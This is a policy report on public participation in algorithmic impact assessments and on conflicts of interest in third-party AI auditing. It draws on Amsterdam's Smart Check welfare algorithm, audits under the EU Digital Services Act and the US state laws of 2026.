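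Inviting other groups doesn't guarantee that they will influence the assessment. At a 2024 workshop reported in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University said that projects involving frontline workers and community members rarely give them real power over what to measure. Domain experts often have no part in defining the measures either, which he said can lead to misleading evaluations. Another speaker, Alex Givens of CDT, said that when advocates asked why New York's Local Law 144 didn't require audits for disability discrimination, they were told it would be too hard to measure. She suggested creating advisory councils of people from affected groups.

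### What can still change at each stage

An objection that could have stopped a project in its first month may achieve only a small adjustment two years later.

| Stage | Whose contribution matters most | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to build or buy | People the system would decide about, advocates, frontline staff | The aim, and whether to have a system at all |
| Design | Domain experts, frontline staff, affected people | What the system predicts, which data it uses and which errors count as the worst |
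| Testing | Developers, independent assessors, people who can tell whether the test cases are realistic | Cut-off scores, safeguards and the weight given to different data |
| Launch | Buyers, regulators, frontline staff | Whether to go ahead, on what scale, and how people can appeal |
| Use | Affected people, frontline staff, advocates | Individual decisions, and the next version |
| Withdrawal | Affected people, regulators, courts | Compensation for past errors, and what replaces the system |

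Participants face a timing problem. A job applicant can't say whether a future hiring tool will misread the gap in her career, because there is nothing to try yet. Once the tool is running she can find out, but by then the employer may have signed a contract, retrained its recruiters and moved the staff who used to read applications. Scholars of technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma: people can't see a technology's effects until it has become hard to change.

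The Ada Lovelace Institute, in *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* (2022), says it is unclear whether any one moment is best for assessing a system's impact. The institute suggests repeating an assessment after events such as a major redevelopment of the model. It also points to medical devices, which manufacturers and regulators keep monitoring after hospitals start using them.

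Organisations often consult people at only one stage, or bring them in late. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) points out that many community-based methods involve people in the design phase but don't go back to them after deployment. For *Human rights in AI impact assessment*, Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab interviewed 15 people who develop or assess AI in Dutch public bodies. Some worked at national institutions that were trying out IAMA, a Dutch questionnaire on algorithms and human rights. Legal and privacy officers joined these trials only later, and the institutions had no procedure for including outsiders. The teams struggled to judge whether an AI system was the best option given its effects on people's rights, and it wasn't clear who should decide.

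The dilemma is worse for some questions than for others. Before a tool exists, people can judge its purpose, the burden it would place on them and what would count as success, but not its error rates. Holstein recommends settling the definition of success with domain experts before anyone builds the tool. An assessor could therefore consult affected people about the aim at the start and about the results after testing. The later consultation is only worthwhile if the organisation can still abandon the tool, for instance because its contract lets it cancel after a trial.

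### Finding participants and keeping them

Organisations don't always know whom their systems affect. An employer has a list of the people who applied for a job, but not of those who never applied because an algorithm didn't show them the advertisement. *RelAItionship Building* (2025) describes a database intended to help AI developers document how projects recruit participants, so that others can learn from them.

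Recruiting whoever is easiest to reach has drawbacks. Companies that want ordinary users to test a system often turn to crowdworking platforms, which pay people to do small online tasks. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a project to design audit tools with educators in Hawai'i, warns that this may not produce the best results. A crowdworker in another country may well miss an error about Hawaiian culture that a local teacher would notice. Research on user audits has also often neglected young people, according to *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025), although an earlier study found that they could identify harmful biases in AI systems their peers had made.

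Letting other people speak for those affected can be risky. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* summarises research on the use of AI in welfare decisions, in which people who didn't receive benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers rewarded them for realistic estimates. A welfare office that consulted a panel of typical residents could therefore wrongly conclude that its clients were comfortable with a new system. Advocates know the clients better, but they mostly meet people whose claims have gone wrong.

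To take part, people also need time, money and an explanation they can follow. *The urban right to AI* (2026) finds that many participatory projects depend on training, facilitation, translation and sustained pay. For the workshops in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), the organisers wrote detailed image descriptions for blind and partially sighted participants, repeated them during the sessions and added breaks. They still warn that participants may see no immediate benefit, such as more accurate pictures from the models people use. Someone who keeps describing bad experiences to researchers without seeing any change has good reason to stop taking part.

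Confidentiality makes it harder for participants to give informed comments. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that private companies don't have the same duties of disclosure as public bodies and may be reluctant to share commercial details. A job applicant who can't find out which data a hiring tool uses can describe her experience of it, but she can't object to its use of a particular variable.

### What the NHS and Canadian assessments require

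In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute worked with the NHS AI Lab, a unit of Britain's health service, on a detailed process for assessing medical AI. The process, described in the institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), applies to researchers and companies that want data from the National Medical Imaging Platform, a collection of medical images. The institute reviewed existing assessments, interviewed 20 stakeholders and then developed the process in several rounds, according to techUK's *Event round-up*.

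The plan includes a participatory process and terms of reference for a data access committee. It also gives companies a strong incentive to cooperate, because they must complete the assessment to get the images. Most consultations lack this leverage over private developers.

The plan's timing is less favourable, because the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment user guide* (2022) is for teams at either an early or a late stage of development. Patients who met a team early could question what it planned to build. Those who met it when the product was nearly finished could still influence the safeguards, but the team would already have chosen the product's purpose. The institute wanted extensive trials of such assessments before they became established practice or law. It left open who should take part, who should pay and how participants' conclusions should feed into the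 design, but argued that some participation is better than none. The plan is only a proposal, so it can't show whether patients would change any product.

Canada has gone further in making assessment a formal duty. Its Algorithmic Impact Assessment, introduced in 2020, covers automated decisions by federal departments. A government directive requires them to publish the completed forms, five of which were public by February 2022.

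An organisation can publish an assessment without consulting anyone about it. Skoric and colleagues describe the Canadian tool as a tick-box self-assessment without a clear or mandatory process, which suggests that a department could complete it without speaking to outsiders. The Ada Lovelace Institute found it unclear whether members of the public could discuss or contest the published findings. Both descriptions date from the tool's early years, so they may not reflect what departments must do now.

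Making consultation compulsory wouldn't guarantee that it was done well. Public participation in impact assessments comes from environmental assessments, which usually have a legal basis. Skoric and colleagues note that critics still complain of their poor public consultation, high costs and weak monitoring.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted far more widely about its welfare fraud algorithm than most organisations do about theirs, but went ahead even though the people it had asked to represent welfare clients opposed it. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis.

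The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. At the time, caseworkers read each welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model that would send fewer people to investigators and be right more often. The city predicted that the model would save €2.4 million a year, and thought it could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

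An algorithm had contributed to a national scandal in which the Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam therefore chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and scored each applicant on 15 characteristics, such as their assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, along with stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

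Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, a municipal commission on personal data and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. The city also had a Participation Council at the time, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and advocates. City staff first presented the plan to this council in autumn 2021, about two years after design work began, and met with it twice more.

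In response to the members' comments, the city reduced the number of variables it was considering and removed some that might introduce bias, including age. But in March 2022 the Participation Council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that using an algorithm on every applicant was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. The council then stopped taking part.

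Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have approved, because its members felt too strongly about the benefit system and feared another scandal. The 3% figure also doesn't quite match the model's target, applications with significant errors, whether or not they were fraudulent. Even so, proportionality was a reasonable objection, and the members could raise it without seeing any test results.

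In May 2022 the city ran the first model on recent applications. Experts then investigated those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they automate a task. The table shows which applicants each method was more likely to flag wrongly.

| Method | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants | Women |
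| First model | Non-Dutch applicants, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Adjusted model, before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men |
| Adjusted model, in the live pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22% |

These comparisons depend on which measure of fairness the city chose. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones, so by this measure it was biased against people without Dutch nationality. But among the people it flagged, 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch didn't need investigating, so by that measure the Dutch were worse off. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Welfare clients know that burden well, but the Participation Council had withdrawn by the time of these tests.

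To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had needed investigation, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and it did the reverse among those who had not. This almost eliminated the difference between the two groups, but widened a gap that already disadvantaged full-time parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model could treat migrant women unfairly even if it treated migrants fairly overall.

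Amsterdam said in the *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. Elected city councillors learned about the project in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote.

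The pilot ran for about three months in mid-2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was barely better at finding applications that needed investigation. One cause was the training data, in which more than half of the cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off score, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

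Part of the reversal may have been chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, the rate for women would be 22% higher, but the difference wouldn't be statistically significant. Data protection law also prevented Lighthouse Reports from seeing individual records, so it had to rely on the city's totals, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own results. The uncertainty didn't help the project's defenders. De Koning said the city couldn't "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating.

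His team wanted about another year to improve it. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with such bias. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* summary dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

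Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that going back was also a decision. Van der Vliet replied that her group had always said the existing process was discriminatory. She and other advocates would have preferred the city to deal with rising living costs and clients' experience of being distrusted. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Officials could have considered these ideas in 2019, before they committed to detecting errors.

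### Consultation without power

Critics of participation argue that it can make a project look legitimate while leaving all the decisions with the organisation that runs it. *The urban right to AI* says that organisations can choose which suggestions to adopt and keep control of the agenda. Amsterdam dropped age from its model, a change compatible with the project, but rejected the demand to stop the project altogether.

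The city later presented the episode as a success for participation. openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, a municipal collection, lists Smart Check among its examples and says that the Participation Council gave "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use. It mentions that the city discontinued the algorithm, but not that the council had asked the city to do so.

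In January 2024 the elected city council abolished the Participation Council. The official notice, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), says an evaluation had found that the system wasn't working properly. The city promised a replacement and said it would meanwhile consult organisations that represent welfare clients. The notice doesn't connect the decision with Smart Check, but the abolition shows how insecure an advisory body can be when the government it advises can abolish it.

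An American example suggests that official records can also obscure who took part. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines documents from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, about an algorithm that the county introduced after an external ethical review and two evaluations. The county wrote that community engagement had been a priority, and cited six meetings about the project. The outside participants it named were service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Researchers had documented the concerns of affected families in 2019, but no official document shows that the county received, considered or rejected them. The families may have spoken at meetings without anyone recording it, but a reader of the documents can't tell what they wanted or why the county did something else.

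Governments can reply that they have to balance the interests of all residents, and that 15 appointed people shouldn't overrule elected representatives. Amsterdam's consultation also changed the model, and the city was unusually open about testing it and stopped when the results were poor. The criticism is most convincing when an organisation cites a consultation as if it were consent. A simple safeguard would be to publish participants' objections in their own words beside the organisation's response. Under Amsterdam's guidelines, officials should already explain their choices "honestly and clearly".

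### Rights to object and paid panels

A stronger remedy would be to give participants a binding right to object. Skoric and colleagues cite an Ernst & Young survey of assessment methods, which identified a "go/no-go" decision as one of five key considerations. Under such a decision, the organisation doesn't proceed if the assessment finds a system too risky. If welfare clients had held that power in Amsterdam, they could have stopped Smart Check in March 2022, more than a year before the model scored a live application.

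A veto would have had two drawbacks. It would have ended the project before the city discovered the biases of its own caseworkers, who would have continued as before. It would also have made the choice of members matter much more, because a small group would have been deciding for tens of thousands of welfare clients. A more modest right would let an objection force a public vote by elected representatives, with written reasons. IJmker and her colleagues would then have debated Smart Check a year earlier. Amsterdam's experience can't show how well either right would work, since the Participation Council had neither.

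A right to appeal an individual decision may correct an error, but it comes too late to affect the system's purpose. In research that the Max Planck Society describes, the prospect of a right to appeal raised people's trust in welfare AI only slightly, and affected people still rejected it.

People who had no say in a system before it was used sometimes get a say by going to court. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) collects cases in which individuals, campaigners, workers or regulators challenged an AI system. In one, an American state used an algorithm that assigned people too few hours of care and failed to account for some medical conditions. A federal court found that the state had violated due process, a state lawsuit invalidated the algorithm, and in 2019 the state replaced it. The people who sued had a say at the withdrawal stage, but only after the algorithm had cut their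 care.

Payment lets more people take part, but it doesn't give them power. Members of Amsterdam's Participation Council could already receive a monthly allowance. A panel that lasts for the whole project may do more, because its members can question the aim before there is a system and examine the results afterwards. Amsterdam set up such a panel in 2024 for a project on recognising objects in images of public spaces. According to the city's own guidelines, the panel's members work alongside experts throughout research and development and have gained a detailed understanding of the technology, but the guidelines don't specify what the panel changed. The city also acknowledges that panels take a lot of time and involve few people. Members who work with developers for years may also come to think like them.

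### Do ordinary users find faults that experts miss?

The most practical argument for wider participation is that it makes audits better. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) introduced its title as a term for people noticing and investigating a system's faults while using it. They may work alone or together, and some have technical training. Expert audits often miss serious problems that users quickly notice after a system's release, according to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022). *WeAudit* (2025) cites several studies in which users found harmful biases in image generators that expert auditors had missed.

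Millions of users bring their own languages, jobs and histories to a system, so they can find problems in situations that a few experts would not think to test. Companies have tried to use what users know. In 2021 Twitter invited the public to look for bias in its image-cropping algorithm, and OpenAI has since asked outsiders for examples of problematic outputs through a public contest and a network of red teamers.

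*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) recounts these efforts and explains their limits. Like experts, volunteers can't cover every possible input. They may also have to invent harmful requests themselves, which is more of a burden than reviewing examples someone else has prepared.

Software can reduce the work. With a tool called IndieLabel, a person labels a small sample of the texts that a model has classified. The tool then estimates how that person would label the rest by finding similarities between people's judgements. This lets someone without programming skills look for patterns across a whole dataset. *MonitrLLM* (2026) cites 2022 research by Lam and colleagues that found non-technical people could lead audits of entire systems if they had help forming hypotheses, collecting evidence and communicating results.

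In workshops for *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), users who examined search engines identified social harms and harms to people's knowledge that technical tests seldom reveal. But after one ranking model gave them satisfactory results, they began to trust it and became less able to find its faults. An auditor could reduce this effect by giving participants some results with known errors and checking whether they notice.

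The evidence is weaker on how much users add to a competent expert audit. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), 16 people at a conference workshop examined four invented case studies of AI systems for harms to queer communities. The organisers say most participants had related professional knowledge and were not typical members of those communities. They also didn't run a conventional audit of the same systems, so they can't show that their method finds harms that technical audits miss. They present the workshop as a proof of concept.

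A better test would give users and experts the same system and the same amount of time, then have independent judges compare the faults they reported. The judges would also need to count false alarms, since a larger group will usually report more of them as well as more real faults.

Even if users do find more, their reports can't establish how common a fault is. Holstein suggests alternating between interviews and observation, which help assessors decide what to measure, and measurement, which shows whether a local finding holds more widely. For instance, an applicant might report that a hiring tool rejected her because of a two-year break to care for a parent. An auditor could then submit several hundred pairs of applications that differ only in that break. The auditor might never have thought to run this test without her report, and the employer could dismiss the report alone as bad luck.

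## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor?

The auditor who tests those pairs of applications will probably work for the employer. Under New York's Local Law 144, the employer or the vendor of its hiring tool chooses and pays the auditor, and under the DSA the largest online platforms choose and pay theirs. This creates a conflict of interest, because an auditor can lose money by reporting what it finds.

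### How the conflict works

A company that commissions an audit can influence the result at four points:

1. It chooses the auditor, and can avoid firms that have criticised other clients.
2. It pays the fee, which limits how long the auditor can spend looking for problems.
3. It agrees the scope, and can leave out whatever is most likely to fail.
4. It decides whether to hire the auditor again, and may buy other services from the same firm.

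The prospect of repeat business can give an auditor a financial reason to report favourably, even if nobody offers a bribe. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $5,000 on each yearly audit, and a satisfied client renews 90% of the time. The auditor can expect nine more audits from that client (0.9/0.1), worth $45,000. If an unfavourable report lowers the chance of renewal to 50% from then on, the auditor can expect only one more, worth $5,000. The unfavourable report therefore costs the auditor $40,000 in expected profit, eight times what it makes on the audit itself.

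Clients' influence over the scope of an audit can be hard for outsiders to see. Deloitte's *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* (2024) mentions in a footnote that the platforms under audit had themselves decided that some provisions of the DSA were not obligations, and had treated them as out of scope. Some of these decisions may well have been correct, since not every clause of a law imposes a duty.

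Defenders of the system reply that auditors depend on their reputations. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by Transparency Coalition, gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result. The coalition is an American advocacy group that worked on some of this year's state laws on AI audits. But reputation is a limited safeguard when failures can stay hidden. Enron's bankruptcy exposed its false accounts, whereas a biased hiring tool can run for years without its bias being exposed, because rejected applicants seldom learn the reason.

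### Assessors without a contract

A journalist or academic who has no contract with the company avoids all four problems. The Wall Street Journal could publish whatever its automated TikTok accounts revealed without risking the loss of a client. But such assessors usually have to work from outside the company and find their own funding. Amnesty International had money and expertise but couldn't finish its audit in Telangana because it lacked access to the system.

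A company that grants access voluntarily gains influence over the evaluator, because it can refuse access next time. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes this objection to the rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI models. He imagines an evaluator who fears losing a job offer and his invitation to the next evaluation if his report is anything short of glowing. Bak-Coleman argues that the forum's rules can't deal with the promise of future access. He adds that the rules' check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that donors to evaluators may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

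Bak-Coleman is a fierce critic of the forum, and loopholes in a rule don't prove that any evaluator has softened a report. The dependence he describes is real, though it varies between organisations. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" but wouldn't threaten the organisation's existence. The same loss would very likely threaten the existence of a group that only tests unreleased models.

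The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September and signed by more than 100 people, also calls for stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. It asks that developers neither own nor govern the evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings. It also asks each developer to admit several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree. This would make it harder for a developer to rely on a single compliant evaluator, but developers would still choose whom to admit.

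### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from industrial pollution. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants, run with the regulator. About half were randomly assigned to a new system, while the others continued to hire their own auditors.

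Under the new system, each plant got a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers then visited a random sample of plants and repeated the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Many auditors reported values just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants cut their pollution in response by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

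Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the auditors knew how to measure pollution and had misreported it because of their incentives. But the experiment introduced random assignment, central payment, repeated measurements and a bonus for accuracy together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

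### From chimneys to software

A factory auditor measures the amount of dust in a volume of gas and compares it with a legal limit. An engineer who repeats the measurement soon afterwards can expose a false reading. Some software audits can be checked in nearly the same way. If a hiring tool selected 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and the employer keeps its records, anyone can recalculate the impact ratio as 0.8 and show that an auditor who reported 0.95 was wrong.

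Other questions have no agreed answer to check against. Two honest auditors could disagree, for example, about whether a platform had properly assessed its systemic risks under the DSA. In the security study described earlier, two assessors with the same rubric and evidence gave the same score only 60% of the time. A regulator who treated every disagreement as dishonesty would punish many honest auditors and teach the rest to say as little as possible.

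Random assignment also can't fix a badly chosen test. If New York City assigned auditors at random, they would still have to compare applicants at the median score, even if the employer used a much higher cut-off. They would, however, have less reason to choose the data that made the tool look best. The general finding from Gujarat, that auditors report differently when the auditee doesn't choose and pay them, probably applies to software, but there is no basis for expecting an effect of the same size.

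### Three firms and 17 platform audits

The DSA provides the largest body of evidence on paid audits of algorithmic systems. Article 37 requires these audits every year and limits the relationship between auditor and platform. The auditor may not sell the platform related non-audit services in the 12 months before or after the audit, and the fee may not depend on the result. An auditor may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Within these limits, the platform still chooses, pays and replaces its auditor.

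Nineteen services published their first audit reports in late 2024. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). All three belong to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that advised auditors to withhold a conclusion in many cases where the European Commission was already investigating the platform.

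Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, reports that EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok. These included the duties to protect minors and assess systemic risks, which are among the most important in the Digital Services Act. EY argued that the European Commission might have significant evidence that EY hadn't seen. Holznagel objects that nothing in Article 37 allows an auditor to skip a duty for this reason, and that EY itself reported that Meta had cooperated fully. An auditor could have given a conclusion based on the evidence it had and stated that the Commission might know more.

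Auditors also let their clients interpret much of the law. In its contract with Meta, EY agreed not to offer legal interpretations. Where the law required Facebook to act "without undue delay", EY quoted the company's own definition, which was 72 hours for one provision on complaints. The law requires platforms to offer an option for recommendations that aren't based on profiling. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's version of this option didn't stay switched on, but EY's report didn't mention a problem.

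This caution has a reasonable defence. Legislators left many terms undefined, and the Commission's rules for these audits refer to benchmarks that the platforms supply. If an accounting firm defined "undue delay" itself, a court could later disagree. Holznagel accepts that bolder auditors would reach more varied conclusions, as lower courts do, and considers this an advantage. His answer is convincing for terms that someone has to interpret before an audit can begin, because an auditor that adopts the client's definition is only checking whether the client follows its own policy.

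When auditors are left to interpret a duty themselves, they can reach the same conclusion using different standards. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared audit reports on eight platforms' duties concerning influencer advertising. The auditors found every platform compliant, although they understood the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour.

The auditors offered no opinion on algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of the platform's algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports. EY explained that algorithms may not work as intended and may introduce bias, but Holznagel points out that these are reasons to examine them.

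### When candour lowers the grade

In their study of four platforms' first reports, Solarova and colleagues also compared what the auditors admitted with what they concluded. Auditors reached negative conclusions when they acknowledged that they couldn't verify something, but they passed comparable claims that had little support.

One of the duties concerned users' control over recommendations. KPMG wrote that it couldn't confirm that users' choices had worked throughout the year, because it didn't get enough evidence about all the changes TikTok made to its recommender system. EY reported that it had inspected YouTube's recommendations before and after a change of settings and found an effect, but it didn't say how large the effect was or whether it lasted. For Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the option was available and easy to reach.

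The reports on advertising to children followed a similar pattern. The law forbids advertising based on profiling if a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. EY stated that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" YouTube's method of telling minors from adults, but published no accuracy figure or description of the test. In Meta's reports, the age that users gave was enough for reasonable certainty, which made it unnecessary to test whether the company could identify children who lied about their age. Both companies received positive conclusions.

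If this pattern is general, it gives auditors a bad incentive, because a client would get a better grade from an auditor who looked less closely or said less about the gaps. The evidence is suggestive but thin. TikTok's was the only KPMG report among the four, so KPMG may apply a stricter standard than EY. The researchers also read the public versions, which may omit tests described in the confidential ones. A separate verdict for "not enough evidence", with a duty to say what was missing, would at least stop honest uncertainty from looking like a breach of the law.

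### What happened to the critical auditor

Unlike the large accounting firms, FTI Consulting, which audited X, gave conclusions on duties that the Commission was investigating. It was also the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. It reported, for example, that X had claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but failed to produce it.

X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, and for the second round it hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating, a practice the Commission had not formally addressed by December 2025. Albert sees the switch to BDO as a sign that platforms can get rid of an inconvenient auditor. He also acknowledges that the law doesn't require a platform to keep the same auditor, and that other EU rules on auditing make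 companies rotate theirs. Nobody outside X can prove why it changed auditors, but other auditors could see that FTI lost a client after writing the harshest report of the first round.

Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act audits* counts 23 services in the second round of audits, published in late 2025. Nineteen received a negative overall opinion, which seems at first to contradict the idea that auditors favour their clients. Only the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat's was positive with comments.

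These opinions are less severe than they sound, because one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. The figures below show how the conclusions on individual duties changed. They come from KPMG (2026), which audits platforms and so has an interest in the system's reputation.

| Conclusion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
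| Negative | 11% | 6% |

If 6% of conclusions were negative, an audit covering 80 duties would contain about five negative conclusions. The platforms may have improved between the rounds, but the figures can't distinguish this from a change in auditors' methods, or from auditors withholding conclusions on the most contested duties. Paid auditors are clearly willing to fail a client on some duties. The first round gives much less reason to think that they will do so on the duties that matter most, since X was the only service to fail on systemic risk.

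The newest round was still coming out in December 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now measured their protection of children against guidelines the Commission had published in July 2025. This gives auditors a public standard that they lacked in the first round. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of every visitor, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, which shows that a critical auditor doesn't always lose its client.

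### Will accounting firms set the methods?

Before the first reports appeared, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that traditional auditors would dominate this work. Researchers had spent years developing ways to test how algorithms behave. Terzis and colleagues feared that large firms would replace these methods with standard procedures, or weaken them through subcontracting, tight deadlines and the competing demands of a varied business.

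Much of this prediction held in the first rounds. Three firms dominated the work and mainly checked procedures and documents. They also agreed through their coalition on when to say nothing. Once several firms have adopted a method, a regulator may accept it as normal professional practice, and a newcomer with a more demanding test will look like the outlier, as FTI did in 2024.

Large firms do have advantages. They have enough staff to examine a global company within a year, they have procedures for handling confidential data, and they depend less on any single client for their income. A platform also has hundreds of controls that have little to do with algorithms, such as its handling of complaints, and accountants know how to check these. Accountants could sensibly check those controls while specialists test the recommender systems, provided the specialists could publish their own findings.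 The question of who should audit what is becoming more pressing now that the DSA covers ChatGPT, because auditors will have to assess a general-purpose chatbot against the law's duties.

### The American measures of 2026

In the United States, three states and the White House adopted measures on outside assessment in 2026. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) explains that these measures appeal because outside assessments could involve fewer conflicts of interest and more kinds of expertise than internal reviews. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that most affect people, or "do more to protect AI companies than people".

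California's SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that would assess AI models and systems. The governor approved it on 9 September, according to the official text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Transparency Coalition explains that a state agency will convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for these organizations. The law therefore starts the process of deciding what a good assessment is, but doesn't yet provide a test that a model could pass or fail.

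The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of auditors. The Transparency Coalition says that only registered auditors may offer or conduct AI audits. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, auditors may not audit a company in which they have an interest likely to impair their objectivity, or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The second ban covers pending job offers, which Bak-Coleman found missing from the AI Evaluator Forum's rules. Auditing firms may not punish employees who report wrongdoing. The state can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

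Illinois went further in one respect by making audits compulsory. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July. The Act requires major developers of the most advanced models to have an independent third-party audit every year. It also requires them to write, publish and update their own framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. An auditor who checks whether a developer follows its framework is relying on a standard that the developer wrote, much as EY relied on Facebook's definitions.

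Virginia's HB 797 only commissions a study, in which a legislative commission is to recommend how the state could license independent auditors. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

An accord between the White House and large AI companies, released on 29 September, calls on developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess their internal controls. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion piece, criticises the accord for not saying who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from the minimum qualifications she recommends. That interest might influence her preferred solution, but her description of the gap doesn't depend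 on it.

| Measure | Who may audit | Against what | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Independent verification organisations | Standards that working groups will help to develop | Procedures still to come |
| California AB 1405 | Registered auditors without a disqualifying interest | The law regulates auditors' conduct and sets no test for models | A state agency, with referral to the attorney general |
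| Illinois SB 315 | An independent third party | The Act's safety duties, including the developer's own framework | The public can read published results |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Possibly a state licensing agency |
| White House accord | Outside auditors or evaluators, without further definition | The developer's internal controls | No outside body; a committee of the developer's board oversees the findings |

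"Third party" in these measures means someone outside the company, which would include a contractor the company hires. Most of these audits would be second-party audits in the terms used earlier.

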